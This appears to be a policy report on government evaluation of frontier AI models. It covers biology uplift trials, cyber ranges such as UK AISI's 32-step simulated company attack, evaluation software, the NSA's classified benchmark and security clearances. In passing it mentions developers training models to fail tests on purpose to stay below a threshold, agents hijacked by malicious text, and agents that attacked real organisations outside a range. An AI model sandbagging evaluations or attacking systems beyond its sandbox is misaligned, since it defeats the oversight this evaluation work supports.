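When few people in either group succeed, luck can easily hide a real difference. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed with the internet and a model truly raises that to 9.2%, which is 1.4 times as many. In groups of 76, that is about seven successes against five. The standard error of the difference between the groups is:

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

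Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *n* is the size of each group. The result is 4.4 percentage points, well above the real difference of 2.6 points. A trial like this has roughly a 15% chance of detecting the effect.

To have a 90% chance, using the same one-sided 5% threshold as Hong and colleagues, each group needs approximately:

*n* = 8.57 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

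| Success with the internet | Success with a model | Ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | About 70 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 3 | About 110 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | About 350 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% | 1.4 | About 1,800 |
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 | About 100 |

The top row uses the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial. Those rates made about 75 people per group seem enough. Outside experts and forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. The researchers calculate that, at the actual success rates, they had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

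The trial doesn't support the idea that modest effects on each task multiply into a larger effect over a whole project. It estimated that help from a model made people 1.3 times as likely to finish all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the help had made each task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the effects had multiplied, people would have finished all three 2.7 times as often.

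Testers can detect the same 1.4-fold effect with about 100 people per group if half of the internet group succeeds, as the last row of the table shows. A testbed with a limited budget should therefore measure progress through many smaller steps, some of them fairly easy, and keep the complete sequence as a check for large uplift.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people pick up through practice. If novices failed because they lacked it, better chatbots may not help them much, but the next generation of models could change the result if the failures came from bad advice by the models.

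*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 had requested materials for the DNA assembly task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had requested several components, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right components in their last attempt. Of these, 29 also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

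The success rate among people with a workable plan could therefore be as high as 41%, much higher than 12 out of 77 (16%). Both obstacles mattered, since 17 people had a workable plan and still failed. But 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, and they handle badly worded questions better, so Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift.

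Others at SecureBio, the biosecurity group that carried out this analysis with RAND, go further. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. However, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found models comparatively weak on questions that need an expert's intuition about the best approach. Neither argument deals much with people who have some training, and a trial restricted to novices would leave them out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers.

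### Other laboratory studies

The US government has some experience running such trials. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of how models with vision and voice help people in a laboratory. Los Alamos initially planned to test experts on a safe stand-in task. The published pilot instead used ten laboratory employees with no bench experience and OpenAI's text-based o1.

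In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked participants to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three with only the internet had finished. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

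The pilot was more useful as a rehearsal. In early sessions, the version of ChatGPT with video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. On a written test, a grader who had never seen the machines might have missed this mistake.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should describe in detail how people use a model and should not aim for statistical significance, since people and circumstances vary too much. They also prefer tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Such tasks would reveal a model that turns beginners into competent technicians, but they are poor at detecting modest effects, as the Active Site trial found. Detailed descriptions help in designing safeguards, but an official deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one also needs a numerical estimate of uplift with a margin of error.

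There is little other laboratory evidence. Anthropic ran a controlled study with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*. Transformer reports that UK AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Nobody outside the institute can tell how much the model contributed without a comparison group's success rates, although the finding sounds more worrying than the Active Site result. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models.

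Testers can also have skilled staff, rather than novices, try a model's ideas. UK AISI has checked selected protocols this way. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 propose changes to a harmless laboratory procedure, tested the changes, and returned the results to the model for another round. This method measures how good the model's science is and needs far fewer people than an uplift trial.

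### Harmless stand-ins and the rules on dangerous organisms

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy people ill, and level 2 is for moderate hazards. Level 3 is for organisms that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and staff handle them in sealed cabinets in rooms with controlled airflow. Level 4 is for the most dangerous pathogens, which often have no treatment, and staff typically wear full-body suits with their own air supply.

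The United States also keeps a list of select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. A laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture before holding one, and everyone with access must pass an FBI security check. The rules also cover some genetic material that someone could use to make a listed virus.

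A trial with novices and a real select agent would be reckless even if it were legal. A beginner could infect themselves or others, and a successful participant would leave with a skill the government is trying to keep rare. Evaluators therefore use harmless organisms that call for similar skills. Active Site worked at biosafety level 2 and chose tasks that didn't combine into anything dangerous. Romero-Severson and colleagues rank safety first among their criteria and say that no likely error should create a hazard.

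Using harmless stand-ins for pathogens limits what the results show. A harmless virus may be easier to make than a dangerous one, and a model that helps with it might refuse to help with a pathogen, so evaluators have to test refusals separately on a computer. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in the autumn of 2026, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

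### The government's laboratories

| Laboratory | Main work | What it could offer a testbed |
|---|---|---|
| National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), Fort Detrick, Maryland | Assessing biological threats and analysing evidence from biological crimes | Specialists who know which steps stop attackers |
| US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, Fort Detrick | Vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for troops | Scientists with practical experience of the most dangerous pathogens |
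| CDC, Atlanta | Tracking disease, responding to outbreaks and inspecting select-agent laboratories | Advice on realistic tasks and safety |
| Lawrence Livermore, California | Detecting and identifying pathogens, often with heavy computing | Biologists and classified computers at one site |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Genetic analysis and modelling of epidemics | Staff who have already run an uplift pilot |
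| Pacific Northwest, Washington State | Chemical analysis of microbes and proteins | Independent checks on what a sample contains |

NBACC is the closest match for classified biology tests. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, has laboratories at biosafety levels 2, 3 and 4, and often helps the FBI. It had more than 180 staff in 2017, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland lawmakers move to block Fort Detrick biolab shutdown* (2017). The administration proposed closing it that year, but the House voted for its full $60 million budget, according to Tradeline's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center Awarded Full Funding* (2017). Battelle later won a contract worth up to $480.6 million over ten years to keep running it, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Awards Battelle $481 Million To Manage Biodefense Center*. In early 2026, investigators sent its forensic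 arm more than 1,000 samples from an illegal laboratory in Las Vegas, according to an opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026).

The Integrated Research Facility, another laboratory at Fort Detrick, belongs to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and studies diseases such as Ebola. A letter published by Senator Chris Van Hollen's office cites a WIRED report that the Department of Health and Human Services ordered the facility's research to stop in April 2025. Maryland lawmakers were still asking about its future in March 2026, according to *Protecting U.S. Biodefense and Pandemic Preparedness* (2026), from Rep. April McClain Delaney's office.

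NIAID as a whole is turning away from biodefence. About a third of its $6.6 billion budget supported work on emerging diseases and biodefence, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page*, President Trump's budget request for 2026 also proposed cuts at the CDC and at the Energy Department's Office of Science, which oversees Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

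These changes threaten a testbed's access to experts more than its access to laboratories. An uplift trial with harmless organisms needs a level 2 laboratory, and universities and companies have thousands of those. It is much harder to replace someone who has spent years working with a dangerous pathogen and can tell whether a harmless task resembles the difficult part of that work. The high-containment laboratories already exist, but none is meant for putting dozens of novices through an eight-week trial. The government would have to adapt one or hire an organisation like Active Site.

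### Trials take longer than models last

Hong and colleagues started laboratory work on 26 June 2025, finished on 22 August and published on 18 February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the trial, and participants got access to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. At Los Alamos, 17 months passed between the announcement and the paper, which came out a year after o1's release.

OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in about ten weeks in the summer of 2026. Eight weeks of bench work would barely fit between those releases, even if volunteers were already recruited and the ethics review was complete. It can't fit into the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409.

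A testbed can work around this by using laboratory trials to calibrate its faster tests. If it ran one large trial a year, it could see which on-screen scores best predicted success in the laboratory and rely on those when a new model arrived. It could also keep every question that novices asked and put the same questions to each new model, which takes days. Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of older and newer models suggests that repeating the questions would detect improvements in advice. Repeating them can't show what a novice would have done with better advice, so the laboratory trials would have to continue.

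Officials need approved tasks, a laboratory on call and a standing pool of volunteers to keep such a programme going. The Active Site trial involved more than 150 people, each paid by the hour for up to 156 hours.

### What to keep secret, and who decides

The law makes nuclear weapons information secret from its creation, but officials can classify biological findings only if the government owns, produces or controls them. Private researchers therefore decide for themselves whether to publish. Active Site's advisory board, which included virologists and national security experts, weighed the risks of publishing its trial results and approved publication. If the government had commissioned the same trial, officials could have classified the results, so any contract should specify before the work starts who will review them.

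The case for secrecy is strongest for information that would save an attacker work, such as a complete protocol for a dangerous pathogen, a list of the steps at which a model corrected a common error, or a method for getting past DNA suppliers' checks. UK AISI already withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. Success rates, sample sizes and descriptions of harmless tasks help an attacker much less, and other scientists need them to find mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues could revise the account of the Active Site trial only because they had its transcripts and notebooks. If the trial had been fully classified, officials might have continued to believe that 56 people had chosen the right materials.

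Secrecy also complicates the United States' position under the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. The convention's members promise never to develop, produce, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also promise not to help anyone else make biological weapons. Defensive work is allowed, so the purpose and scale of a test matter as much as the organism.

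Written tests don't produce any biological agent, and trials with harmless organisms are easy to justify. It is harder to justify a secret experiment in which government scientists test a model's instructions by trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Officials could call this defensive, since they need to know what the model can do. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so another government that learned of the experiment would have to rely on Washington's account of its purpose, and might start similar work.

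Arms control specialists raised this objection to NBACC in the 2000s, when the government planned to study potential weapons there in secret. A testbed can avoid most of the problem by using stand-ins, having treaty lawyers review every laboratory test, and including the programme in the annual biodefence declarations that treaty members exchange. If officials thought they needed a real pathogen to answer their question, they should also have to explain why an expert's judgement of the written protocol wasn't enough.

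## Cyber ranges, the NSA's classified benchmark and shared software

Testers can run a cyber test entirely on computers, without volunteers or a laboratory, and often have results within days. They can also repeat it on every new model and share it with other agencies. To do that, they need common software, questions developers haven't seen, and simulated networks they can copy and reset.

### Evaluation software

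UK AISI wrote a program called Inspect for running its tests and released it as open-source software in May 2024. An evaluator writes each test as a task with four main parts:

- a dataset of questions or challenges, each with its correct answer and any files the agent needs
- a solver, the method for getting an answer, which may be a single prompt or a loop in which an agent uses tools
- a sandbox where the agent's commands run, which may be one isolated container or a network of virtual machines
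- a scorer, which compares the result with the correct answer or sends it to another AI model for grading.

An evaluator can change one part of an Inspect test without rewriting the rest. To run the Cybench puzzles on a new model, for example, the evaluator changes only the model's name. Inspect also saves every message in a log, so another agency can read the transcripts or regrade old answers with a better scorer.

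In January 2025 US AISI released a version of AgentDojo that runs in Inspect. AgentDojo is a public test of whether malicious text can hijack an agent. The research group METR later switched from its own software to Inspect. Outside contributors have added more than 100 ready-made tests to a shared library, including Cybench. A bug in shared software can distort everyone's scores in the same way, though anyone can read Inspect's code and report the bug.

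Agencies can use Inspect on unclassified systems straight away. On a classified network, staff have to get each new version through the checks on incoming files. If a scorer relies on an AI model, that model has to run on the classified network too, because the answers can't leave it.

NIST's program, Dioptra, mainly tests how well machine-learning models withstand attack, for instance whether small changes to an image make a model mislabel it. A researcher combines an attack, a defence and a measurement into one experiment, and Dioptra records the settings so that others can repeat it. That makes it useful for checking an image recognition system before an agency buys it, but much less useful for watching an AI agent work through a network for hours.

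In July 2026 NIST also launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a service in which NIST runs the tests itself. Outside organisations supply original data that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it, according to NIST's road map (2026). Developers submit their models, NIST tests them on the hidden data, and the scores go on a public leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. The first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

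AITE started with results from a single model, and NIST wants it to grow to hundreds of tasks. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's scores on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. The *FAQs* also commit NIST to protecting data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that isn't classified. AITE therefore can't take classified questions about weapons, and none of its first tasks concerns dangerous abilities. But its staff are getting practice at running other people's models on hidden data, which a frontier testbed also has to do.

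### Keeping the questions secret

A developer that has the test questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. Published questions also end up in the web text that developers collect for training. If a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the questions and can really solve a share *p* of the rest, its expected score is:

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*

A model that has memorised 20% of the answers and can solve 30% of the other problems will score 44%. Testers can look for memorisation by comparing the model's scores on published and secret questions of equal difficulty, though equal difficulty is hard to prove.

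Each time a test runs on a developer's own machines, the developer could keep the questions. Testers who work this way need either a steady supply of new questions or a binding promise that the developer will delete the used ones.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. When thousands of people run a public test, some will notice a wrong answer in the key or a task that nobody can complete. Only the people who wrote a secret test and a few colleagues can look for such mistakes. Evaluators can get some outside checking by publishing a sample of tasks and releasing old questions once they have replaced them. If the questions would help an attacker, evaluators can instead let a few independent experts read them under a nondisclosure agreement. Those experts need clearances if the questions are classified.

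### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

UK AISI began with capture-the-flag puzzles like those in Cybench, which test one skill at a time. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute started building its own cyber ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, were too simple for advanced systems, and seldom included defenders watching for intruders.

In the range called "The Last Ones", an agent with standard hacking tools attacks a simulated company network, with the final goal of copying sensitive data from a protected internal database. It has to explore the network, break into machines, steal credentials, move between computers and reverse-engineer software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. When the record of an attempt gets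 too long for the model to read, the software condenses it.

UK AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. A government with skilled hackers on its staff could get a more reliable figure by timing them on the same network.

| Range | Model | Full completions | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | April |
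| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December |

The results for the first two ranges come from UK AISI and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The results for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra's total excludes a twelfth run that an unrelated technical fault cut short.

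Ten attempts are few enough that, if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still be at least three completions ahead about 13% of the time by chance. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so it probably did improve. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts show only, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at least 78%.

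A long chain of steps also makes small improvements look large. If every step is equally hard and an agent gets one try at each, an agent that succeeds at a single step with probability *p* completes the whole 32-step attack with probability *p*³². An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps therefore completes about 3% of its attempts. To complete 30%, it needs a success rate of 96.3% per step, and to complete 60%, 98.4%. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but the same effect explains why a model can go from almost never completing an attack to completing it reliably within one or two releases. Evaluators should therefore also report how many steps each agent completed, as UK AISI does for The Last Ones.

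### What a range leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes UK AISI's warning that its ranges lacked defensive tools and people responding to the attack, and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. In a real company, an intruder who set off alerts by scanning every machine might be locked out within minutes. The range can show whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses, but not whether it can do so unnoticed. UK AISI said it couldn't be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

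Zero Energy, the harder range that UK AISI reported on in December, deals with some of these faults. Help Net Security describes it as a fictional research company with three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and computers: corporate, management, and research and development. The network has single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that detects attacks on individual machines. The agent begins without a login for any of the three groups. To win, it must recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the chief administrator's password for the research network.

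UK AISI did not plant a route through Zero Energy, whereas SpecterOps, the company that helped build it, advertises ranges with "known completion paths" in *Cyber Ranges for AI*. A known path shows testers that the range can be solved and makes partial progress easy to measure, but it may reward an agent for guessing what the designers had in mind. Without a planted path, nobody could be certain that the network was breakable until a model broke it, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became better evidence of its limits once the Astra models had succeeded.

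Zero Energy still has no security team or automated system to respond to an attack. It has no cloud services, which most organisations now use, and no real users. UK AISI also had to turn off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Evaluators use these nested machines because they are easy to copy, so a range suited to repeated tests can have weaker security than the network it imitates.

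A misconfigured router also helped the models. It let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. UK AISI plans to correct this and to test agents from starting positions both inside and outside the network.

A range can also understate what a model can do, because a real attacker might have better agent software, more money or a skilled person directing the agent. UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, and Engadget reports that the institute treats its results as a minimum. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Infosecurity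 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### Ranges the US government already owned

The US military has run cyber ranges for more than a decade. The Defense Department's National Cyber Range Complex grew out of a project by DARPA, the department's research agency, and its original site is in Orlando, Florida. Engineers use it to test whether weapons and other systems can withstand cyberattacks, and it can handle classified work. Cyber Command's teams practise on the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, an online platform they can reach from their own bases.

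The Energy Department also has cyber ranges, including the ARIES Cyber Range at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, which simulates energy systems and can connect to real equipment. NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence* offers it as a safe, isolated environment for attacking AI models. Sandia National Laboratories wrote minimega, open-source software for setting up large networks of virtual machines.

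Most of these ranges were built for people, who need different things from a range than AI agents do.

| | Exercise for people | Test of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | One long exercise, or a few | Ten or more for each model and setting |
| Between runs | Staff can take hours or days to restore the network | Software restores an identical copy in minutes |
| Copies | One large network may be enough | Many at once, isolated from each other |
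| Control | A person at a screen | A programming interface |
| Judging | Instructors watch and discuss | Automatic scoring, with complete logs for experts to read |
| Main danger | Mistakes by a trainee | An agent that attacks real systems outside the range |

Resets matter because an agent may change passwords, break services or leave files behind, which would change the test for the next agent. Suppose testers want ten attempts from each of four models, and each attempt takes 15 hours. With one copy of the range, the attempts would take 25 days, or more than two months if staff needed a day to restore it after each one. With ten copies and automatic resets, testers could finish in under three days.

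Testers can't copy physical equipment this way. A range with real power-grid devices may support only one agent at a time, and an agent could damage the devices. So it makes sense to run most attempts on virtual copies and save the real devices for checking whether attacks that succeed in simulation also work outside it.

The model also has to be able to reach the range. If the weights are in a Top Secret enclave and the range is on a Secret network, somebody has to build an approved connection or move one of them. Existing ranges therefore need adapting, but the government already has buildings, network designs and people who know how real intruders behave. It could also buy copies of ranges from a company such as SpecterOps, which markets its AI ranges to government agencies.

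Before UK AISI could trust a new cyber range, it had to compare it with an existing one. UK AISI reports that in July 2026 it ran seven models on both ranges, for a total of 122 runs. This comparison led to the incident in which agents attacked real organisations.

### What the public knows about the NSA's benchmark

Executive Order 14409 set a deadline of 1 August 2026 for the benchmark. Three days later, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a White House official's statement that the voluntary framework was complete. Officials were already discussing what to do next. The statement doesn't establish that the benchmark was in use by then, and the government has published no results from it.

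Outside accounts differ on who built the classified benchmark. In its list of the order's tasks, the Congressional Research Service names the NSA as the lead agency, along with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and the Defense Department. Tom's Hardware names the NSA, CISA and NIST. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) names the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. All three include the NSA and CISA, but nobody has said publicly which employees or contractors wrote the benchmark's tasks.

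Tom's Hardware reports that the NSA also sets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and CISA. Developers might not learn whether their models have crossed it, because the government need only tell them "as appropriate", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

In late August the NSA's deputy director declined to name the companies taking part, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The headline suggests the agency wanted more access than it had. CAISI's public agreements with five developers don't show which of those developers have given the NSA a model under the new framework.

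Axios reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. In mid-October, Conner listed who had access to it among the unknowns. The public also doesn't know how many tasks the benchmark has, what budget each model gets, whether testers turn the safeguards off, or how many models have crossed the threshold.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that a developer can't see or contest the benchmark, and wrote that it can decline the program but not the label. He is right about the label for any model the NSA can download or buy access to. But the agency can't benchmark an unreleased model without access to it, so a developer that refuses can at least delay the label until release. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

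### For and against a secret benchmark

A published benchmark could help the people the government is trying to stop. Hickok, who criticises the order, accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. The most realistic tasks might use unfixed software flaws or techniques from the NSA's own operations. A developer that knew the tasks could also train a model to fail them so that the model stayed below the threshold.

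Secrecy also lets the government use knowledge that companies don't have. OpenAI's Chris Lehane made a similar point when he welcomed the order, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, arguing that the government has access to classified systems and a better view of threats, while companies understand their models and how to test them. The benchmark needs both kinds of knowledge, which are hard to combine if a company's best engineers have no clearance to see the tasks.

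The main objection is that outsiders can't see the test and so can't correct it. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Researchers and smaller developers can't find out how officials chose the threshold or whether they apply it consistently.

Zero Energy shows the value of such checking. UK AISI disclosed the range's faulty router and missing defences, so anyone using the results can take them into account. If a secret range had the same faults, the NSA might overrate a model's abilities, and an affected developer would have no way to know. UK AISI reported its own mistake, so a competent agency can find some errors without outside help. But UK AISI also announced when two models beat its hardest range, whereas if models had beaten every task in the NSA's benchmark,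 people outside government might not find out for years.

The threshold will also become outdated. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. By then, a threshold from August 2026 might cover models that anyone can download, and the NSA would need to raise it for the label to identify only the most capable models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for money. Officials with security clearances would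 still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services.

This would be an improvement, since the centres could check the tasks in advance without delaying the test of any particular model. But they are less independent of the government than of developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, is a major sponsor of such centres. The NSA itself sponsors another centre on the federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Assessors would be more convincing if they could also report to Congress.

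Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tasks classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether officials are reviewing their models. A screen based on computing power would miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking, so the NSA should still be able to test models that fall below it. The agency could also publish how many models it has assessed and what share crossed the threshold. Neither figure would reveal a task, and outsiders could see that the threshold was out of date if almost every new model crossed it.

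## Security clearances and hiring

Graders need a security clearance to read the NSA's benchmark or a model's answers about nuclear weapons. Getting one usually takes months, and the engineers who know the most about frontier models can earn far more outside government. Executive Order 14409 gives testers 30 days with a model, so a testbed has to hire and clear its staff well before the model arrives.

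### The people a testbed needs

Machine-learning engineers connect the model, build the agent software and try to bring out the model's full ability. Biologists, hackers and weapons scientists write the questions and judge the answers. Security staff guard the enclave, monitor the agents and check files entering and leaving it.

In a small office, one person may do several of these jobs. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a job notice from CAISI, describes a role that includes writing evaluations, maintaining the software that runs them, tracking foreign progress in AI and briefing officials.

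Few people have the skills for this work and also meet the government's conditions. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance, which rules out many of the foreign-born researchers at American AI companies. Most people who hold a clearance built their careers in the military, the intelligence agencies or the weapons laboratories, where few worked on training frontier models. An engineer who has both the skills and the clearance can usually earn more outside the federal government.

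A testbed can manage with fewer cleared engineers if it divides the work. Uncleared engineers can build and debug the agent software using harmless questions, then pass it to cleared staff who run it with the classified ones. But uncleared engineers can't read the logs when something breaks in the classified room, so at least a few engineers need full access.

### Five kinds of permission

| Permission | What the holder may see, if their work requires it | Where a testbed would use it |
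|---|---|---|
| Secret | Information classified up to Secret | Secret cloud regions and some military cyber ranges |
| Top Secret | Information classified up to Top Secret | Top Secret cloud regions |
| Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) | Intelligence in the particular compartments the holder has joined | Cyber tasks that draw on the NSA's sources or techniques |
| L | Confidential Restricted Data, and other information up to Secret | Support work at a weapons laboratory |
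| Q | Restricted Data and other information up to Top Secret | Nuclear weapons questions and their answer keys |

The Energy Department issues L and Q clearances, which ClearanceJobs (2025), a recruitment site, treats as roughly equivalent to Secret and Top Secret. SCI access is added to a clearance, and access to one compartment doesn't give access to another.

A team that tests a model on both cyber attacks and nuclear weapons may therefore need both SCI access and Q clearances. One person can hold both, or two people can split the work if neither has to see the other's questions.

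### From the form to the decision

Engineers can't apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency or an approved contractor must sponsor them, as USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* notes. The process then goes roughly like this:

1. The sponsor decides what access the job requires and sends the applicant a long questionnaire.
2. Staff check the form, the applicant's fingerprints and the most useful records. If they find no problem, the agency can let the applicant start work.
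3. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and any crimes. They may interview employers, neighbours and relatives.
4. An adjudicator reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance.
5. The agency briefs the new holder, who signs a nondisclosure agreement. Automated checks of public and government records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

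The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, carries out most investigations. In a fact sheet, DCSA (2025) says it is responsible for 85% of the government's clearance decisions. Some agencies add their own requirements. The CIA, for example, requires applicants to take a polygraph test, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*.

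The best recent figures are in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting, and in a ClearanceJobs article that gives DCSA's clearance times for contractors.

| Measure | Level that includes Secret | Level that includes Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work, April–June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days |
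| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| The council's target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |
| Whole process for defence contractors, average of all cases | 197 days | 243 days |

The contractor figures look much worse partly because they include the slowest cases. The council has published both kinds of average for the investigation stage alone. For the level that includes Top Secret, the fastest 90% took 67 days and all cases took 82. The slowest tenth must then have averaged:

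(82 − 0.9 × 67) / 0.1 = 217 days

About one applicant in ten waits around seven months for the investigation, before anyone starts deciding whether to grant the clearance. Many AI researchers have studied abroad or work closely with foreign colleagues, and investigators need time to check those contacts, so a testbed's recruits may be more likely than most applicants to face that wait.

Deciding whether to grant a clearance can take even longer than the investigation. A contractor's Top Secret clearance takes 243 days: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. Hiring more investigators would do little to shorten the decision stage.

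The government may be processing clearances faster. The council's figure for the fastest 90% of higher-level clearances fell from 205 days to 148 in one quarter. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in December 2025 that the official timeliness data were not reliable enough for oversight, so the size of that drop is uncertain. In February 2026, GAO found that agencies were missing their goals in nearly every phase and that Top Secret clearances had taken longer each year since 2022. The council is also concerned about a growing backlog of investigations.

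CISA, which helps run the government's cyber testing scheme, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September, according to its acting director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency was rebuilding after cuts in 2025.

### Interim access and transfers between agencies

Roughly 80% of new workers start before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Permission to start work doesn't by itself give them access to classified information. They also need an interim clearance, which an agency can grant while the investigation continues.

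A president can grant interim clearance at any level. In January 2025, Trump gave White House officials interim access to Top Secret and sensitive compartmented information (SCI) for up to six months. Homeland Security Newswire cites a report that one of his aides then worked for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process. Ordinary contractors get less access, since an interim Secret clearance doesn't cover SCI or Restricted Data.

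A testbed should be cautious with interim access, because it lets people see classified information before their background investigations are finished. Such access is easier to justify for an engineer who repairs a sandbox on a Secret network than for someone who will read the answer key for test questions about nuclear weapons.

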